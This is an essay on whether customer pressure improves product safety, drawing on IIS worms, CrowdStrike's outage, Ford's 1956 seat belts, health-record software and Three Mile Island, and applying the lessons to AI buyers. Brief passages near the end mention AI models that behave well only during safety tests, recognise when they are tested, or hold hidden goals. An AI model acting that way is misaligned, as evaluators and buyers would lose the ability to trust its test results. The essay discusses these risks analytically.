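In 2001, Code Red and Nimda, two worms (programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves), attacked Internet Information Server (IIS), the Microsoft software that many companies used to run their websites. Both worms exploited flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. Nimda did not infect computers that had the recommended free patches, according to eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*. But someone had to keep installing the patches, and Gartner analyst John Pescatore had already warned that IIS had a high total cost of ownership.

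Gartner then told companies hit by both worms to look into alternatives immediately, naming Apache and iPlanet, which it said had much better security records (The Register (2001)). These customers were in a better position than most AI buyers are today, because the people struggling with the product worked for the organisations that had bought it, a well-known adviser had named safer products, and Apache was free.

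Few customers switched to a competitor's server after Code Red. Smith (2001) reported in *Netcraft Web server survey September* that about 80,000 internet addresses stopped running IIS, but only around 2,000 of them were running a competitor's server. Most owners seem to have taken their sites down or blocked access from outside. The number who switched was probably higher, since some may have changed addresses when they changed servers.

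In October, 131,417 sites replaced IIS with other software (Bekker 2001, in *Netcraft on IIS*). These were only 1.4% of the sites on Microsoft's software. The total number of sites on that software grew by 1.2 million in the same month, according to the internet research company Netcraft (2001).

IIS's share of active sites, which exclude unused addresses, did fall, from 30% in September (Redmondmag's *Netcraft* (2001)) to 26.6% in December. The largest monthly fall happened mainly because Homestead, a free web host, had cut off many of its users. Netcraft concluded that IIS's share of active sites had changed little over the year. Microsoft's share of all sites was 30.8% in December and 28.9% the following October (Prettejohn (2002), in *The October 2002 Netcraft Web Server Survey*), so any later move away from IIS was also small.

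Most customers could patch Microsoft's software more easily than they could leave it. The patch was free and quick to install, while a company that switched to Apache might have to rewrite its website's programs. After Code Red, Netcraft found far fewer vulnerable e-commerce sites on IIS. Netcraft thought this was because the worm had been too disruptive to ignore and Microsoft had made the repair convenient by combining several fixes in one patch.

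Microsoft changed course anyway on 15 January 2002, when Bill Gates told all employees in a memo on "Trustworthy Computing" that security would take precedence over new features. It was the company's third security initiative in a year, according to Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, and The Register suspected a publicity exercise. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022), the security specialist Michael Howard recalls explaining software flaws to Gates in a two-hour meeting in December 2001 and giving him a book on writing secure code. Microsoft (2012) wrote that security problems had been threatening trust in software. Since so few customers had left, its executives were probably reacting to public criticism and to what customers might do next.

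The product did improve. The next version of IIS came with many features switched off, and the main editions of Windows Server 2003 did not install it unless the customer chose to (Microsoft's *Security Changes in IIS 6.0*). Microsoft reported issuing 9 serious security bulletins in the first 320 days of Windows Server 2003, compared with 40 for Windows 2000 Server. But Microsoft decided what counted as serious, and a single flaw can do enormous damage. In August 2003, a year and a half after the memo, the Blaster worm spread around the world through one Windows flaw.

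### What the Air Force got from Microsoft

John Gilligan, the US Air Force's chief information officer, wanted Microsoft's software to arrive with secure settings already in place. Opponents held up his initiative for nearly three years, according to Nextgov's *Lessons From A Software Revolution* (2010). He then raised it with Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, when the Air Force was about to renegotiate its contracts. Ballmer quickly agreed, according to a press account that Schneier quotes in *Secure Version of Windows Created for the U.S. Air Force*. Microsoft had already done some of the work, so it knew how to provide what the Air Force wanted.

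The Air Force's deal with Microsoft replaced 38 software contracts and nine support contracts, and all 525,000 personnel had to use the standard settings to reach the network (SC Media's *How to cut patchwork and save a cool 100m*). Gilligan said the main reason for it was "probably security" (Route Fifty's *Microsoft pact with Air Force could be model for DOD* (2004)). Lopez's *New agreement will strengthen network security*, from the Air Force's own news service, also put security ahead of savings.

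However, the Air Force did not pay more for security. The $509 million deal was expected to save it over $100 million, because one large contract cost less than dozens of small ones. The Air Force did give up convenience, since its units could no longer choose their own settings. So the case shows how much a large customer can get by bargaining, but not what it would pay for a safer product. Other customers benefited after the White House told all federal agencies in 2007 to adopt standard secure settings for Windows, which built on the Air Force's work.

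### CrowdStrike kept its customers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software that crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike over losses it estimated at more than $500 million. Customers knew which supplier, product and update to blame. The stranded passengers were not CrowdStrike customers.

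Nearly all the customers stayed. In the first full quarter after the outage, CrowdStrike's gross retention was over 97%, down less than half a percentage point (Cybersecurity Dive). Gross retention is the share of existing customers' recurring revenue that a company keeps, excluding any extra products they buy. At the end of January 2025, CrowdStrike had $4.24 billion in annual recurring revenue (CrowdStrike (2025)), so half a percentage point was worth about $21 million. The company had added a net $224 million in the previous three months.

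One quarter was too soon to judge because many customers were mid-contract and could not leave yet, but they did not leave in large numbers later either. Recurring revenue was 20% higher in July 2025 than a year earlier (CrowdStrike (2025)), and it grew another 25% over the next 12 months, while retention increased (CrowdStrike (2026)). CrowdStrike called the summer of 2025 a "reacceleration", so the outage may have slowed new sales for about a year.

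Retention figures can also miss concessions. CrowdStrike offered customers extra products and more flexible terms after the outage. A customer that renewed at the old price with free products added would count as fully retained, so some angry customers probably got better deals.

Customers had sensible reasons to stay. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said they trusted the company's ability to stop breaches (CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO*). Kurtz had an interest in saying so, but the outage was a failure of testing, not of protection against hackers. Replacing security software on thousands of computers is also slow and risky. Most importantly, the outage revealed a weakness in how CrowdStrike released updates, but it didn't show whether rivals were any more careful, so a customer who left might have paid a lot to move to a company with the same weakness.

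Few customers left CrowdStrike after its first outage, but the company still changed how it releases updates. It began sending them out in stages, so that a fault would appear on a few computers first, and gave customers more control over when to install them. The company had already apologised and testified to Congress, and another such outage could have ruined it. Fear of a second failure seems to have mattered more than the loss of customers.

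### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

Car buyers in the 1950s made their own choices and risked their own lives, but doctors made most of the complaints. The American Medical Association asked manufacturers in 1954 to consider fitting all cars with seat belts, according to Ronan (1979) in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation. Researchers at Cornell University had found that being thrown out of a crashing car more than doubled the risk of significant injury, but many drivers thought it was safer than staying inside.

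Ford used the Cornell research in its 1956 models. Stronger door latches, a steering wheel designed to absorb impact and a safer mirror were standard, while seat belts and padding cost extra. Ford spent a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget on promoting safety. General Motors (GM) outsold it, and Ford dropped the safety theme within months. The industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell", a lesson the museum The Henry Ford repeats in *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*.

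The sales figures do not support that lesson. Ford's share of new cars rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while GM's stayed at 50.8%. Ronan concludes that safety did sell. But his figures also show that Ford's share rose from around 27% in February 1956, when the campaign was ending, to about 28.5% by the end of the model year, after Ford had gone back to advertising style and speed. GM had also restyled its Chevrolets that year while Ford had hardly changed its cars, so market share can't show whether the safety campaign helped or hurt sales.

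Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than expected. That is close to 14% of the Ford Division's 1.47 million customers, the same share that told Ford safety was their main reason for choosing the car. If the officials based their estimate on that answer, they counted every such buyer as an extra sale, even though some would have bought a Ford anyway.

Sales of the optional equipment are better evidence, because buyers could refuse it and still get the car.

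| Option on a new Ford | Share of buyers in its first year |
|---|---|
| Safety padding (1956) | 45% |
| Automatic transmission (1951) | 25% |
| Seat belts (1956) | 11% to 14% |
| Tinted glass (1952) | 6% |
| Power steering (1953) | 4% |

Ronan gives both figures for seat belts without explaining the difference. Belts for the front seat cost about $30 with installation, when a new Ford cost around $2,000. At least one buyer in ten was therefore willing to pay about 1.5% more for a safer car, and Ford underestimated demand so much that it ran short of buckles. This was real demand for safety, though it came from a minority of buyers, who were protecting their own families. *The Greatest Show of Love* (University of Illinois Archives, 2022) reports that some owners later took their belts out.

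Buyers also had trouble telling good seat belts from bad ones. The magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands in 1956, and two-thirds failed to meet minimum standards. The failures included belts that Chevrolet, Pontiac, Studebaker and Packard offered on their own cars. The carmakers' trade association, which GM dominated, had opposed an attempt to set a common standard.

Every Ford buyer benefited from the standard safety features, including those who cared only about the engine. Cornell's researchers found that the new latches reduced door openings by up to 60% and the new steering wheel halved chest injuries. Competition also encouraged safety for a while. GM had planned not to offer belts, but changed its mind within months of Ford's announcement.

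Why Ford gave up so quickly is still disputed. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader wrote that GM executives had pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes would put people off driving. Ronan estimates that the delay in adopting belts led to 200,000 deaths over ten years, but this assumes that everyone would have had and worn belts from the start.

### Nader, the 1966 law and crash ratings

Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) argued that carmakers knew how to build safer cars and chose not to. GM hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing. Congress passed a law in 1966 that let the federal government set safety standards for new cars, and seat belts soon became compulsory equipment. Nader's campaign put pressure on Congress and the public, and did not depend on drivers switching to safer makes.

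Requiring seat belts in cars did not protect people who left them unfastened. In the early 1980s, fewer than one in five American drivers wore seat belts, and use rose sharply only after states began to require drivers to wear them. A similar problem arises when staff turn off an AI tool's safeguards or use another tool.

From the late 1970s, the government also crash-tested new cars and published the results, which it later turned into star ratings. Insurers added their own tests in 1995. Buyers could compare makes in the same test without understanding the engineering. In 1956, they had depended on Ford's brochures, which showed crashed Fords next to crashed Chevrolets. The ratings gave carmakers a reason to exceed the legal minimum, but they came after the law had required basic protection in all new cars.

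### Physicians and their computers

Many US physicians dislike the electronic health record software they use to write notes, order tests and look up results. In *The Association Between Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability and Professional Burnout*, 870 physicians gave their systems an average of 45.9 out of 100 for usability. That was in the bottom 9% of scores from more than 1,300 studies in other industries. Microsoft Excel scores 57 and Google search 93 (MDedge).

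Unhappy physicians may have been more likely to respond. Only 17% of those invited completed the main survey, and 70% of those then asked about usability replied, for an overall response rate of about 12%. If the other 88% would have given an average score of 68, roughly the norm for other products, the true average would be about 65, only slightly below that norm.

Physicians who found their electronic health record systems harder to use were more likely to have burnout, even after researchers adjusted for age, specialty, working hours and other factors (O'Reilly, *New research links hard-to-use EHRs and physician burnout*). Melnick (2020) found that mental workload helped explain the link. Burnout may also make physicians judge their software more harshly, which could explain part of the link.

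Hospitals chose and paid for most of these systems, and many received federal subsidies for doing so. A 2009 law offered the subsidies to hospitals and physicians who adopted certified records and used them in approved ways. The share of hospitals with at least a basic system rose from about 9% in 2008 to over 80% in 2015. Software companies that wanted those sales had to satisfy the certification rules and hospital managers, but they didn't have to please physicians.

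Certification was not always reliable either. In 2017, the software company eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle US government allegations, including one that it had cheated on a certification test. Its software was supposed to look up any drug code, but according to the government, the company had programmed in only the codes that the test required. Buyers of AI would face the same problem with a model that behaved well only during safety tests, though in that case the deception might be unintended.

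Physicians mostly coped by copying text from old notes, finishing their records at home, or having scribes type for them. These workarounds created their own problems, since a copied note can repeat an old mistake. Hospitals that used scribes were paying another supplier to ease the problem, much as organisations buy add-on controls for AI. Few hospitals could easily change systems, because a replacement can take a large hospital several years and hundreds of millions of dollars. Almost a decade after the subsidy law, physicians still gave their software a failing grade.

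### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

The boom in US reactor orders was already over when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979, according to figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. Public fear after the accident therefore did not end the boom, although US utilities ordered no new reactors that year or for more than two decades afterwards.

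| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 to 1974 | 129 | 16 |
| 1975 to 1978 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979 to 1982 | 0 | 48 |

Reactor orders had fallen by 90% before the accident. Utilities had cancelled 124 orders by 2003, 53 of them before 1979. The accident could explain some of the increase from 37 cancellations to 48, but that is only 11 more in four years, and high interest rates and weak demand for electricity were also making reactors harder to justify.

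The utilities' own explanations support the same conclusion. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined the 100 reactors cancelled by the end of 1982. About half of the cancellations involved lower forecasts of electricity demand, and 44 involved trouble raising money. Changing or uncertain regulation contributed to 37, and a loss of cost advantage to 18.

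Safety still had an effect, mostly through regulation and delay. Safety and environmental concerns had helped lengthen the average construction time for a plant from about seven years in 1970 to twelve, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. After the accident, regulators stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and demanded evacuation plans. A utility that cancelled a reactor because it had become too expensive may therefore have been responding to other people's safety concerns.

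Ordinary electricity customers had almost no influence. Most could not choose another utility, let alone a safer reactor. Regulators usually passed most of the cost of abandoned plants to customers and taxpayers, who had little or no control over the decision to build them.

The accident changed how the existing plants operated. In 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect its members' plants. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) says a panel appointed by President Carter recommended creating INPO, while a National Academies report says utility executives led the committee that set it up. INPO's first annual budget was $11 million (Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*), or about $155,000 for each operable reactor. Cleaning up the damaged reactor eventually cost about $1 billion.

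Utilities had a strong reason to watch each other, because an accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book on INPO, credits self-regulation with a surprising success in transforming nuclear safety. But INPO's contribution is hard to separate from that of the government's stricter rules. The plants' reliability doesn't settle the matter either, since they produced 58% of their maximum possible output in 1979 and 57% in 1987, and only later rose to 88%.

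### What changed the products

| Case | Who was unhappy, and who bought | Could buyers recognise a safer product? | What customers did | What changed the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Administrators; their employers bought | Yes, with Gartner's advice | Mostly patched or disconnected their servers | Public criticism, a decision by top management and one very large customer |
| CrowdStrike | Customers and stranded passengers; companies bought | No, since rivals' testing was hidden | Complained and mostly stayed | Fear of a second outage |
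| Cars | Mainly doctors and campaigners; drivers bought | Partly in 1956, more easily after crash ratings | A minority paid for belts | Competition briefly, then law and ratings |
| Health records | Physicians; mostly hospitals bought | With difficulty | Endured the software or worked around it | Little that physicians noticed |
| Nuclear power | The public; utilities bought | Households had no choice | Utilities cancelled orders, mainly over cost and demand | Regulators and the industry's own safety body |

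Exit did little in any of these cases. Microsoft and CrowdStrike lost few customers before they changed, and the people most worried about cars and reactors were often not in a position to leave. In Hirschman's terms, voice achieved more, especially when it came from someone whom the supplier could not ignore. Four conditions recur where pressure worked:

- **The failure was public and had an obvious source.** Nobody had to run a special test to discover that a worm had disabled a web server or that a reactor had melted.
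- **The supplier stood to lose much more than a few customers.** Microsoft risked its reputation with every business that used Windows, and nuclear utilities could have lost permission to operate.
- **Engineers already knew a remedy.** Microsoft could switch off unnecessary features, CrowdStrike could release updates in stages, and carmakers could buy a belt for about $5.
- **Someone with power asked for something specific.** The Air Force wanted particular settings, and Congress gave regulators the authority to require particular equipment.

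The health records case lacked most of these conditions. Physicians' frustration built up over years of ordinary work, with no single disaster to attract attention, and the government was rewarding hospitals for buying the software. Change did not require all of them, though. Ford improved its cars without a sudden public failure, because one of its executives, Robert McNamara, believed in safety and needed something to advertise in a year when Ford had little new styling.

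### How far the cases apply to AI

Famous cases can make customer pressure look more effective than it is. Suppose pressure works in 30 of every 100 cases, and historians write about 60% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. Readers would find 18 successes and 14 failures, and think pressure worked more than half the time. Five cases are also too few to show which of the four conditions matters most. Some of the evidence of improvement comes from the suppliers. All the cases are American, and a different five might have produced a different list of conditions.

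Microsoft's customers most resemble today's AI buyers, because they depended on complicated software that was hard to replace. But attackers kept exposing flaws in Microsoft's software, and a patch could permanently fix a known flaw. An AI model with hidden goals might cause no visible trouble for years, and its developer might not know how to remove those goals.

CrowdStrike's outage is a good analogy for a fault in a widely used AI model, which could affect thousands of organisations on the same day. If buyers respond as CrowdStrike's did, most will keep the model and accept the developer's promise to test more carefully, so developers could reasonably expect to stay in business after one such failure.

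AI has no exact equivalent of a car crash test, because some AI models can recognise when they are being tested. The demand for seat belts in 1956 is also a poor guide to what companies would pay to protect strangers, because car buyers were protecting themselves and their passengers.

The physicians' position is closest to that of analysts and software developers who use AI that somebody else chose. The boards of these users' employers may push for AI as strongly as the federal government pushed for electronic records, and the users' fatigue is just as easy to ignore as the physicians'. But many AI users can try another model in minutes, while a physician can't bring her own record system to the hospital.

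Of the five cases, nuclear power is the most similar to AI in its risk of catastrophe. An accident at one AI company could lead to restrictions on all of them, so careful developers have a reason to want careless ones to improve. But nuclear utilities mostly served separate areas and could share safety lessons without helping a competitor, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. James Ellis asked in a talk why the success of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could not be copied elsewhere (Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*). When a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore oil drilling in 2010, the commission's co-chairman said the body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.
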